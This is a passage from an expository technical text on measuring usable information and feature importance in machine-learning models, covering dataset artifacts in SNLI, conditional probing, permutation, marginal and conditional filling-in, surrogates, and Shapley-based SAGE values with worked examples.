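Shuffling the words only slightly reduces the information BERT can use, although word order often determines whether one sentence entails another. For example, "The dog chased the man" doesn't entail "the man chased the dog." The hypothesis-only column shows a more serious problem with the data set. The hypothesis alone supplies about half of the usable information, even though nobody should be able to tell whether a statement follows from a premise they haven't read. This is probably because the people who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits, such as making trivial changes to the premise, that revealed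 the label.

The class means in the table come from models trained on all three classes. They aren't the usable information of each class on its own, which would be zero. A model trained only on contradictions, for example, would learn to answer "contradiction" every time, with or without the input.

Comparing kinds of input on a single sentence pair is also risky. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a neutral pair about children running around a pole whose PVI rises when its words are shuffled, although the average over the data set falls. Each kind of input has its own model, fitted to the whole data set, so a single pair can easily have a higher PVI with the input that is less informative on average.

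They ran a similar test on a hate-speech data set whose labels are hate speech, offensive language, or neither. The full posts had 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information about the label. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, or 68% of the total. A classifier could therefore do fairly well on this data set by spotting swear words and slurs, so a good score is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise hate speech in polite language.

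### Information beyond another input

In SNLI, the premise is useful only when combined with the hypothesis. Averaged over the three classes, BERT gets about 0.57 bits from the hypothesis and 1.19 bits from the full pair, so adding the premise to the hypothesis provides about 0.62 bits. Copies such as X1 and X2 are each useful alone, but neither adds anything once the model has the other.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, defined usable information for such cases. The information that X adds to a baseline input B is

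$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$$

Usable information obeys a chain rule like the one for mutual information. The usable information in B plus what X adds to B equals the usable information in the two together, because the cross-entropy of predicting from B alone is subtracted in the first term and added in the second.

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know what the layers of a language model encode. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from a layer's activations, and subtract from its score the score of a probe given only the word. The difference can mislead, because it can be negative even when the layer contains information that the word alone doesn't. Suppose a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb.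 Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer's probe would score worse than the word-only probe.

In their method, both probes receive the word as input. One also receives the layer, and the other receives a row of zeros instead. The layer's score therefore reflects only the information it adds to the word, and isn't lowered if the layer lacks information the word already provides.

With several inputs, optional ignorance has to hold for each group of inputs that someone might withhold. Hewitt and colleagues give an example where it fails, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights. That layer mixes all the inputs together, so later layers may be unable to ignore one input while using another. A trainable first layer avoids this problem because it can set the unwanted input's weights to zero.

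The method was applied to ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers. By simple subtraction, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the word alone, and the second gave 0.16 bits more. When both probes were given the word, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half of the apparent drop from the first layer to the second came from information that the word already supplied.

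Ethayarajh and colleagues used the conditional form to check whether the 50 offensive words were informative only because they signalled negative sentiment. Given a post's sentiment, which an automatic classifier had labelled positive, neutral or negative, the words still provided 0.482 bits, compared with 0.490 bits when sentiment was not given. Sentiment therefore explains almost none of the information in the words, at least when measured this way.

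In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied which information about a person helps predict how they will rate a text. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model for each kind of information and tested each copy on people who weren't in the training data. On the four larger data sets, examples of a person's earlier ratings were the most informative. A short description of the person's values, which another language model wrote from those ratings, kept more than 70% of the usable information. Demographic details usually added little, though they were highly predictive in a survey of American opinions, where they included political affiliation.

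The conditional form can also compare the internal representations of two neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats two representations as equivalent for a task if neither adds usable information to the other. This depends on the family of models, since two representations may differ for a restricted family and be equivalent for a more flexible one.

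### What the number describes

Usable information describes a data set and a family of models, not a particular trained model. The hypothesis-only figures for SNLI come from a copy of BERT trained only on hypotheses. They show what BERT can learn from hypotheses, but the copy trained on full pairs may not have learned the same thing. Ethayarajh and colleagues sometimes call V "a model", which makes this distinction easy to miss.

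In the coin example, X2 has as much usable information as X1, although the model never uses X2. The conditional form also gives the two features equal values, and all of these numbers would be the same for a second model that used only X2.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives a starker example, in which two systems each store the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. Each stored state therefore has 1 bit of usable information. One system always answers correctly, but the other is wrong half the time because it doesn't use its stored answer properly.

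Changing the model family can also change how much information a feature appears to hold. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeated the hate-speech test with DistilGPT2, a small text-generating model. They found 0.649 bits in the full posts and 0.563 in a set of offensive words, or 87% of the total, compared with 68% for BERT. Their bits aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they averaged the log-probability over the pieces of text that spell out the label. Still, the finding that offensive words carry most of the information depends partly on the model family.

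The same caution applies to Frey and Ethayarajh's study of Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, decide whether to select or pass over each product listing. Since they couldn't train that model, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which Meta makes available for download, to predict its decisions from the listing's text. They trained separate models for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release. The two decisions were equally common, and the older text had 0.645 bits of usable information about them, while the newer text had 0.143 bits more. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase older listings raised the figure by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished wording alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

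Frey and Ethayarajh see this as a sign that listings are adapting to AI shoppers, whether or not sellers intend it. Their measurements show only that GPT-5-mini's decisions have become easier for Llama to predict from the text. This could be because good listings became easier to select or because bad ones became easier to reject. The measurements also don't show which parts of the text GPT-5-mini's decisions depend on.

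One test in the 2022 paper does examine a fixed model. Training a new copy of BERT for every word in the vocabulary would have been impractical, so Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the copy trained on full inputs, g′, and deleted one word at a time. For a word t, they took the held-out cases of one class that contain it and averaged the rise in log loss:

$$-\log_2 g'[x_{\neg t}](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

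where x with the subscript ¬t is the input without the word. They tried this on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Deleting "book" from ungrammatical sentences raised the log loss by 2.7 bits on average. No deletion from grammatical sentences raised it by more than 0.3.

Because the same model scores both versions, any change in log loss shows that its output depends on whether the word is there. But the size of the change is hard to interpret as information. Deleting a word can make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical, and if the model correctly changes its answer, its log loss rises because the original label is still used. The deletion can also leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, so part of the rise may come from the model's response to unfamiliar input.

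## Getting predictions from a model when features are withheld

Most classifiers need a value for every input, although BERT can process a sentence with a word missing. The hospital model takes 33 numbers, so if the cholesterol reading is absent, something else has to take its place. Scoring a fixed model on a subset of its features therefore requires a rule for handling the rest. This rule turns the full model into a restricted model, which predicts from the known features alone. The restricted model's log-loss gain measures how much those features improve the model's predictions.

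The result depends heavily on the rule for handling withheld features. In the running example, one popular rule makes X1 look more than twice as valuable as another does, and X2 is worth either 0.531 bits or nothing, depending on the rule. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining models all work by simulating feature removal. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the three most popular ways to simulate it are a fixed default value, marginal filling-in and conditional filling-in.

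### A fixed default value

The rule that needs the least computation replaces a withheld feature with the same value in every case, usually zero or the feature's average, so each case takes only one prediction. Zero can be a bad choice because it may be far from any value in the training data. For example, the hospital model's training data included no patients with a blood pressure of zero, since a patient with that reading would be dead.

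If a withheld feature is replaced with its average, the result depends on how the model treats values between the ones it was built for. When X1 is coded as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, its average is 0.5. A logistic regression coin model gives heads a probability of 0.5 at this input, so its log loss is 1 bit, which is right for a forecaster who knows nothing about the flip. But a decision tree that checks whether X1 is above 0.4 treats 0.5 as heads and gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every flip. Its log loss is 1.737 bits, even though the tree and the regression agree on all real data. Covert and colleagues point out that filling in the average assumes independent features and a linear model.

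Replacing a withheld feature with a fixed default measures the difference from one reference case. This can be useful, for example when a doctor wants to compare a patient with someone whose cholesterol is normal, but the result depends on the reference. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares zeros, averages and several ways of filling in values at random, and finds that the choice changes how important the features appear.

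### Permutation

Breiman introduced permutation in 2001 for random forests. An analyst shuffles one column of the test data, so that each case gets some other case's value, and runs the model on the altered data. The rise in loss is the feature's importance. This takes one extra round of predictions and no retraining, which helps explain its popularity.

In the running example, a shuffled X1 matches Y only half the time, but the model still assigns probability 0.9 to the label X1 indicates. The log loss becomes 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits, which is 1.268 bits higher than before shuffling. This increase can't be the information that the model gets from X1, because the label's entropy is only 1 bit.

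The trouble is that the model stays just as confident when its input is random. Permutation compares a working model with a misinformed one, while a measure of information needs an uninformed one. The rise therefore depends on the model's confidence. If the coin model gives probability q to the label that X1 indicates, shuffling cuts the share of correct indications from 90% to 50%, and the loss rises by

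$$0.4 \times \log_2 \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Permuting X1 raises the log loss by 0.234 bits for the underconfident model, which gives probability 0.6, and by 3.986 bits for the overconfident one, which gives 0.999, although both extract the same 0.531 bits from X1. Permutation is a better indicator here that the output depends on X1 than the log-loss gain, which is only 0.002 bits for the overconfident model, but the increase doesn't measure an amount of information.

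### Averaging before scoring

Suppose the analyst instead runs the model many times on each case, drawing a new random value of X1 each time, and scores only the average of the predicted probabilities. Half of the runs give heads a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, so the average is 0.5 and the log loss is 1 bit. The rise in log loss is now 0.531 bits, which is exactly the information that X1 carries.

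Averaging first never gives a higher loss. Write x with the subscript K for the known values, and X with the subscript W for the withheld features, filled in at random. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(y \mid x_K, X_W)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\big[f(y \mid x_K, X_W)\big]$$

The left side scores each prediction separately, as permutation does. The gap between the two sides is 0.737 bits in the coin example, and it can be infinite. In the earlier flag example, X1 is always right when the flag is up and right 80% of the time when it is down. A model that gives the true probabilities assigns X1's answer a probability of 1 when the flag is up. If the analyst shuffles the flag, some cases where X1 is wrong will get a raised flag. The model will then give the true label a probability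 of zero, which makes the flag's permutation importance infinite. Averaging the predictions before scoring them gives X1's answer a probability of 0.9, and the cross-entropy rises by 0.108 bits, which is what the flag adds to X1.

Squared error has a milder version of the same problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts perfectly. They prove that replacing a feature with values drawn from its distribution given the other features raises the loss by exactly twice the variance that remains when only that feature is unknown. Averaging the predictions over those draws before computing the loss would raise it by half as much.

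### Marginal filling-in

Averaging over random values works for any number of withheld features, and the result is the restricted model for marginal filling-in:

$$\tilde f_K(y \mid x_K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y \mid x_K, X_W)\big]$$

For each case, the analyst keeps the known values, copies the withheld ones from a randomly chosen row of the data, and runs the model. The analyst repeats this with other rows and averages the predictions. Covert and colleagues used 512 rows for three of their data sets, so each averaged prediction took 512 runs of the model.

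Copying all the withheld values from the same row preserves the correlations among them but breaks their correlations with the known features. A variant draws each withheld feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the withheld features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes impossible combinations of values even more common, yet the analysts in its study rated this variant's explanations the clearest.

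Marginal filling-in measures how much the known inputs improve the model's predictions when the other inputs vary independently of them. If the model does not use a feature, adding it to the known inputs never changes the restricted prediction.

### Conditional filling-in

Conditional filling-in draws the withheld values from cases that match the known ones. If the hospital model knows only that a patient is 80, it gets the blood pressures and laboratory values of 80-year-olds. The restricted model is

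$$f_K(y \mid x_K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_K = x_K\big]$$

Covert and colleagues prefer this rule partly because it stays as close as possible to the full model. To see why, let g be any predictor that uses only the known features. Its average divergence from the full model is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f(y \mid X)\log f(y \mid X)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f(y \mid X)\log g(y \mid X_K)\Big]$$

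The first term doesn't contain g, so we only need to minimise the rest. Take all the cases with the same known values. Since g gives them all the same probabilities, log g is constant within the group, and we can replace f(y|X) with its average over the group, which is f_K. What remains is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f_K(y \mid X_K)\log g(y \mid X_K)\Big]$$

This is the cross-entropy of g when labels follow the probabilities in f_K. It is the sum of the divergence of g from f_K and an entropy that doesn't depend on g, so it is lowest when g equals f_K.

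Covert and colleagues argue that a less faithful restricted model could exaggerate the damage from losing a feature. But predictions can be close to the model's and still be far from the truth. For example, the coin model that gives 0.9999 has a log loss of 1.329 bits, which falls to 1 bit when both X1 and its copy are withheld.

Their other reason concerns the Bayes classifier, whose outputs are the true probabilities. Averaging these over the conditional distribution gives

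$$f_K(y \mid x_K) = \sum_{x_W} p(x_W \mid x_K)\, p(y \mid x_K, x_W) = p(y \mid x_K)$$

by the ordinary rules of probability. The restricted model is therefore the Bayes classifier for the subset. In the flag example, the true probabilities are 1 and 0.8, and withholding the flag averages them to 0.9, the right answer for someone who sees only X1. The log loss is then H(Y|X_K), and the gain is exactly the mutual information between the label and the known features. One good model gives the answer for every subset, with no further training. Covert and colleagues say that no other rule has this property.

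The conditional distribution is the hard part to find in practice. For one data set with only ten yes-or-no features, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, could pick random cases with the same known values. But with 33 measurements, hardly any two patients will match. One option is to assume the features follow a joint bell curve, which has a formula for its conditional distributions. Another is to give more weight to rows whose values are similar to the known ones. A third is to train a generative model to produce realistic values for the withheld features. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the data from them, with a second encoder that uses only the known features. Any error in the estimated distribution carries over into the log loss.

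### A surrogate trained on masked inputs

A surrogate learns the restricted predictions directly, so nobody has to generate realistic feature values. Frye and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

1. Take a case and record the original model's probabilities with all features present.
2. Choose a random subset of features to keep, and replace the others with −1, a value that never occurs in the data.
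3. Train a second network to reproduce the recorded probabilities from the masked input.

They trained the surrogate to minimise squared error. The best prediction of a quantity under squared error is its average given what is known, so a perfect surrogate would give the same predictions as conditional filling-in. Minimising the divergence instead would give the same result, by the derivation above.

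The table shows the mean squared difference between the full model's output and each restricted model's output on test data. This difference can't reach zero, because partial inputs don't determine the full model's output.

| Data set | Marginal filling-in | Conditional, generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
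| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For drug use, exact matching gives 0.0436, so the surrogate was nearly perfect. The comparison with marginal filling-in is unfair because the conditional average minimises this error by definition. But the results do show that the surrogate approximates conditional filling-in better than the generative model does, and with about a tenth as many model evaluations. However, each new classifier needs its own surrogate, while one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data.

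### Training the model itself with random masking

Developers can also hide random subsets of the inputs while training the classifier. For each subset, the expected log loss on the true labels is lowest when the classifier predicts the true class probabilities given the visible features. A flexible enough network would therefore learn to approximate the Bayes classifier for every subset in a single training run. An auditor wants a surrogate instead, because it learns the original model's behavior, including its mistakes.

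Masked training fits one set of weights to many prediction problems, which may reduce accuracy somewhat on complete inputs. It also produces a different model, so it can't measure how much an existing model uses its features.

Theways developers hide inputs can affect a model's performance. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) tested a network that predicts by adding up a contribution from each feature. On the Abalone data, replacing hidden features with fixed baseline values during training gave an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.860 for values drawn at random from the marginal distribution, possibly because random draws look like real measurements and make it harder for the network to learn which inputs are missing.

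### Retraining on the subset

The most direct approach is to train a new model on only the known features. This requires no artificial inputs, and the gain estimates the usable information in the subset for that family of models. But 33 features have about 8.6 billion subsets, so most people who retrain drop only one feature at a time, which takes 33 extra models.

Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of their ten drug-use features, to predict whether people had taken LSD. They divided the accuracy among the features and got nearly the same result as from conditional filling-in with a single forest. They measured accuracy by drawing labels from the predicted probabilities, so this wasn't a test of log loss. In theory, the two methods should agree when the model is close to the Bayes classifier, but their results could differ greatly for a poor model.

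Retraining measures how well a model could predict without a feature, but shows little about how the original model uses it. If X1 is missing, a new coin model will learn to use X2 instead, and the loss won't rise. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the rise in loss after retraining without a feature its "conditional importance", and the gain from that feature alone its "marginal importance". These terms are unrelated to marginal and conditional filling-in.

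Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, also tried shuffling a column and retraining on the shuffled data. The comparison is fairer because the new model has as many inputs as the old one. They applied this to a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, so someone who chose features by permutation might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

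### What is X2 worth?

Suppose we know only X2 and must fill in X1, the only feature the model uses. Conditional filling-in sets X1 equal to X2, because the two always agree. The model then assigns probability 0.9 to the label that X2 indicates, and X2 gets a gain of 0.531 bits. Marginal filling-in draws X1 at random, independently of X2, so the average prediction is 0.5 and X2 gets a gain of zero.

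The rules also give different results for X1. If X1 is withheld while X2 is known, marginal filling-in raises the loss by 0.531 bits. Conditional filling-in doesn't raise it, because the missing value can be recovered from X2, so the only feature the model uses appears unnecessary. The rules give the same loss when all the features are known and when none are, so the total to divide among the features is 0.531 bits either way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as a source of controversy.

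Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal filling-in with almost the same example. Their function returns its first input and ignores the second, which is a copy of the first. They use Shapley values, which split a total among the features by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which features can become known. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 with conditional filling-in, while the first gets the full 1/2 with marginal filling-in.

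They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and let the others keep their usual distribution. If we conditioned on X2 instead, the likely value of X1 would change too, and we would attribute X1's effect to X2. This seems right to me as an account of reliance, and it doesn't require knowing how the real features influence one another.

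Their experiments are weaker evidence. They used linear models and took the correct credit for each feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal filling-in came much closer to this standard than conditional filling-in did. But for a linear model, marginal filling-in computes exactly this quantity, so the choice of standard guaranteed that it would do better.

### Inputs that never occur

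The main objection to marginal filling-in is that it runs the model on impossible cases, as permutation also does. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and nothing in the training data determines what the model should predict for them.

In the coin example, marginal filling-in can give different results for models that make identical predictions on real data. Suppose a second model gives X1 and X2 equal weight, assigning probability 0.9 to the label they indicate when they agree and 0.5 to each label when they differ. They never differ in real data, so its predictions always match the original model's. With only X2 known, marginal filling-in gives the second model an average probability of 0.7 for the label that X2 indicates, and a gain of 0.363 bits, compared with zero for the original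 model. Conditional filling-in gives 0.531 bits for both. A third model that made other predictions when the copies differ could have yet another gain under marginal filling-in.

Hooker and Mentch show that ordinary training produces such differences. They simulated an outcome that depended on one feature plus a little noise, and added an irrelevant feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Random forests learned the right pattern where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the trees had to extrapolate, and their predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature. Permuting a feature creates cases in those corners, which makes the irrelevant feature look important. The forest's output does depend on that feature there, so permutation describes the forest correctly as a function, but it is misleading about how the forest behaves on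 realistic cases.

Frye and colleagues found a case where marginal filling-in creates outliers when it is used to explain an outlier detector. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from noise, and made outliers by flipping the first five. The detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should rank those five features highest. With marginal filling-in, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Conditional filling-in made far fewer errors. Marginal filling-in mixes values from different rows, which breaks the agreement between features, so the filled-in cases often look like outliers.

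Frye and colleagues' census example is harder to judge. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for over 98.5% of people. Marginal filling-in gave sex no importance in the new model, while conditional filling-in gave similar results for both models. Frye and colleagues see the zero as a failure, because the new model's predictions are about as biased as the old one's. But zero is reasonable as a measure of whether the model relies on the entry for sex. It would mislead only someone who took it as proof that the predictions don't vary with sex, since they can still vary if other features reveal a person's sex.

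Borgonovo and colleagues recently tested how far permutation can go wrong on real data. They compared ordinary permutation with a restricted version that converts each feature to a bell curve, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back. The model was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, and the data were the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas. Ordinary permutation of the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of house prices is 84. Restricted permutation raised it by about 0.72. For one house worth $8,800, the filled-in cases included a predicted price of about minus $1 million.

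The size of the problem depends on the model. Restricting the permutations made much less difference for a random forest on the same data, probably because a forest averages the prices in its training data and so, unlike a regression with interactions, can't predict a price outside their range.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the goal, with marginal filling-in better for understanding a particular model and conditional filling-in better for learning about the world from it.

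Their example of the first kind is a bank that rejects loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. This is expected because changing an input that the model ignores can't change its output. The advice might not help real applicants, who often can't change one feature without changing others.

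For the second kind, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling-in spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal filling-in did. But marginal filling-in did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

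*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) uses causal knowledge about the features to fill in the withheld ones. It draws them from the distribution that would result if someone intervened in the real world to set the known features to their observed values. If X2 is a copy made from X1, setting X2 gives no information about X1, so X2 gets no credit. X2 gets 0.531 bits if X1 is the copy, because setting X2 then determines X1. The method needs a causal graph, or at least a partial causal ordering of groups of features, and most data sets lack one that everyone would accept.

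Conditional filling-in is better suited to measuring information in bits, because only it preserves the link between a Bayes classifier's gain and mutual information. For measuring reliance, it has the serious flaw of crediting features that the model never uses. Marginal filling-in avoids that flaw, but its results can depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

Published importance values aren't always computed the way they are defined. Covert and colleagues define SAGE, which divides a model's log-loss gain among its features, with conditional filling-in, but they used marginal filling-in for their experiments because it is much easier to compute. They warn that marginal filling-in can give a feature such as race a value of zero even if the model depends on postcodes that are correlated with it.

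## Sharing out the information among features

Given a rule for withheld features, each subset S of the features has a log-loss gain v(S), which is the gain when only the features in S are known. The hospital model has 33 features and therefore about 8.6 billion of these gains, but the people running it want one number per feature.

Sharing out the information is hard because the amount a feature adds usually depends on what else is known. With conditional filling-in, X2 adds 0.531 bits for a forecaster who knows nothing and 0 bits for one who already knows X1. Any single figure for X2 has to be based on one of these cases or combine them.

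### Remove one, add one, or average

A summary from MCML (2025), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, sorts importance methods by the comparison they make. Some remove a feature from the full model and measure how much performance falls. Others give an empty model that one feature and measure how much performance rises. Shapley-based methods average what the feature adds to many different subsets. In terms of gains, with D for the full set of features:

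- The leave-one-out score is v(D) minus the gain of all features except this one.
- The one-alone score is the gain of this feature by itself.
- The Shapley value is the average amount the feature adds when the features become known in a random order.

Two small cases show how much these can differ. One is the pair of copies, X1 and X2, under conditional filling-in. The other is the earlier exclusive-or label, which is "yes" when two fair coins, A and B, differ. The table gives each feature's score in bits for a model that outputs the true probabilities.

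| Score | X1 and X2 (copies) | A and B (exclusive-or) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 1 each |
| One-alone | 0.531 each | 0 each |
| Shapley | 0.2655 each | 0.5 each |
| Gain of both together | 0.531 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, but deleting both would remove all the model's information about the label. One-alone likewise gives both coins a score of zero, even though together they determine the label. The scores also don't sum to the total information the features provide. The leave-one-out scores for the coins sum to 2 bits, though the label contains only 1, and the one-alone scores for the copies sum to 1.062 bits, though the copies together provide only 0.531.

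The Shapley value avoids both mistakes by averaging. X1 comes before X2 in half of all orders and adds 0.531 bits, and in the other half it adds nothing. Each coin adds 1 bit if it comes last and nothing if it comes first. The averages always sum to the total, but they hide something. A share of 0.2655 bits could belong to a feature with a copy, to a feature that helps only in combination, or to one that adds 0.2655 bits in every situation. (Partial information decomposition tries to report shared and combined information separately instead of averaging over them.)

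To see what is lost, Covert and colleagues treat a set of importance scores as an attempt to predict v(S) by adding up the scores of the features in S. Leave-one-out scores are accurate when at most one feature is missing, and one-alone scores when at most one is present. Shapley values are the best weighted least-squares fit over all subsets, with each very small or very large subset given more weight than a medium-sized one. Even the best fit can be bad. For exclusive-or, it predicts that one coin alone is worth half a bit, when it is actually worth zero.

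### SAGE

Covert and colleagues call their method Shapley additive global importance, or SAGE. "Global" means that it describes a feature's role over a whole data set, as opposed to one prediction. It applies the Shapley value to the gain of a fixed model:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\varnothing(Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_S(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

Here f with the subscript S is the restricted model for the features in S, and f with the subscript ∅ is the model's average prediction. With d features in all, the SAGE value of feature i is

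$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S)\big)$$

The weights come from the random orders. Feature i is equally likely to have any number of features ahead of it from 0 to d − 1, which gives the factor 1/d. For each number, every group of that size is equally likely to be the one ahead, which gives the other factor.

For X1 in the running example, the sum has four terms. X1 adds 0.531 bits to the empty set (weight 1/3) and 0.531 bits to X3 alone (weight 1/6). It adds nothing to X2 alone (weight 1/6) or to X2 and X3 together (weight 1/3). The total is 0.531 × 1/2, or 0.2655 bits, which is also X1's share when X3 is left out of the feature set.

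### The axioms

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Its main attraction is that it is the only formula that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, or axioms. Covert and colleagues work out what each axiom means for features.

Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the whole, so SAGE values sum to the model's total gain. Symmetry gives equal shares to features that always contribute equally. Under conditional filling-in, this includes any two features that determine each other, such as copies, even if the model uses only one of them. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. X3 gets zero for this reason but X2 doesn't, although the model uses neither.

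Monotonicity means that if a feature adds at least as much to the prediction of one label as to the prediction of another, whichever other features are known, its SAGE value for the first label is at least as high. Linearity means that when gains are added or averaged, each feature's shares are added or averaged in the same way. A model's gain is an average over cases, so a SAGE value is the average of the Shapley values computed for each case from the log loss. These per-case values belong to a popular family of explanations called SHAP.

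SAGE values also don't change when someone transforms a feature reversibly. For example, a gene's activity gets the same SAGE value whether the model receives the raw count or its logarithm. Regression coefficients, which many people still read as importance, can change.

Marginal filling-in uses the same axioms but applies them to different gains, so copies of a feature can get unequal shares. Here, X1 gets the full 0.531 bits and X2 gets zero.

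The same arithmetic can divide other totals. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides the conditional entropy of a single model output among the features. This explains why the model's prediction for a case is uncertain, not whether it is right.

### What a SAGE value means for the Bayes classifier

For most models, a SAGE value is a share of a log-loss gain and nothing more. For the Bayes classifier it has an exact meaning in information theory. With conditional filling-in, as the last section showed, its gain from the features in S is I(Y;X_S). Adding feature i to S therefore raises the gain by

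$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

Write w(S) for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to the set S, which is the chance that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w(S)\, I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

where S runs over all the sets that leave out feature i. A SAGE value is therefore a weighted average of conditional mutual informations, one for each set of features that might already be known. None of them is negative, so the average isn't either. The leave-one-out and one-alone scores are two terms of the same sum, the ones where everything else is known and where nothing is.

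If an imperfect model has learned the wrong relationship between a feature and the label, adding that feature can raise the log loss, and the feature's SAGE value can be negative.

### Sampling random orders

Nobody can add up 8.6 billion terms for the hospital model, especially when each term needs many runs of the model. Instead of listing the subsets, Covert and colleagues sample random orders, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, had done for single predictions. Before starting, they compute the model's average prediction over the data. One round of the algorithm then goes as follows:

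1. Pick a random case, with its true label, and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the log loss of the average prediction on this case.
3. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still withheld m times, average the m predictions, and compute the log loss of the average.
4. Credit the fall in log loss since the previous step to the feature just revealed. If the loss rose, the credit is negative.
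5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every feature is known.

After n rounds, each feature's estimate is its average credit.

Suppose a round picks the order X2, X1, X3 and a flip where X1 is right. The log loss starts at 1 bit. With conditional filling-in, it falls to 0.152 bits when X2 is revealed, so X2 gets 0.848 bits and the other features get nothing. If X1 had been wrong on that flip, X2 would have got −2.322 bits. With marginal filling-in, revealing X2 doesn't change the loss, and X1 gets the 0.848 or −2.322 bits instead.

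One round for the hospital model with m = 512 takes 33 × 512 = 16,896 predictions. That is a lot for one case, but each round updates all 33 estimates, and no single round has to produce an accurate explanation for its case.

The variance of each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds. The program can track this as it runs. If σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i's credits from one round to the next, it stops when

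$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\Big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Big)$$

with t set to 0.01, for example. If the estimates run from 0 to 0.2 bits, the program stops once the largest standard error is below 0.002 bits. This makes sense for ranking features, since the precision adapts to how spread out they are. But the rule covers only the noise from random cases and orders. The proof that the estimates converge to the right values also needs unlimited data, an unlimited m and the true conditional distribution. With marginal filling-in, the program can stop with tight error bars around the answer to a different question.

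### How well it worked

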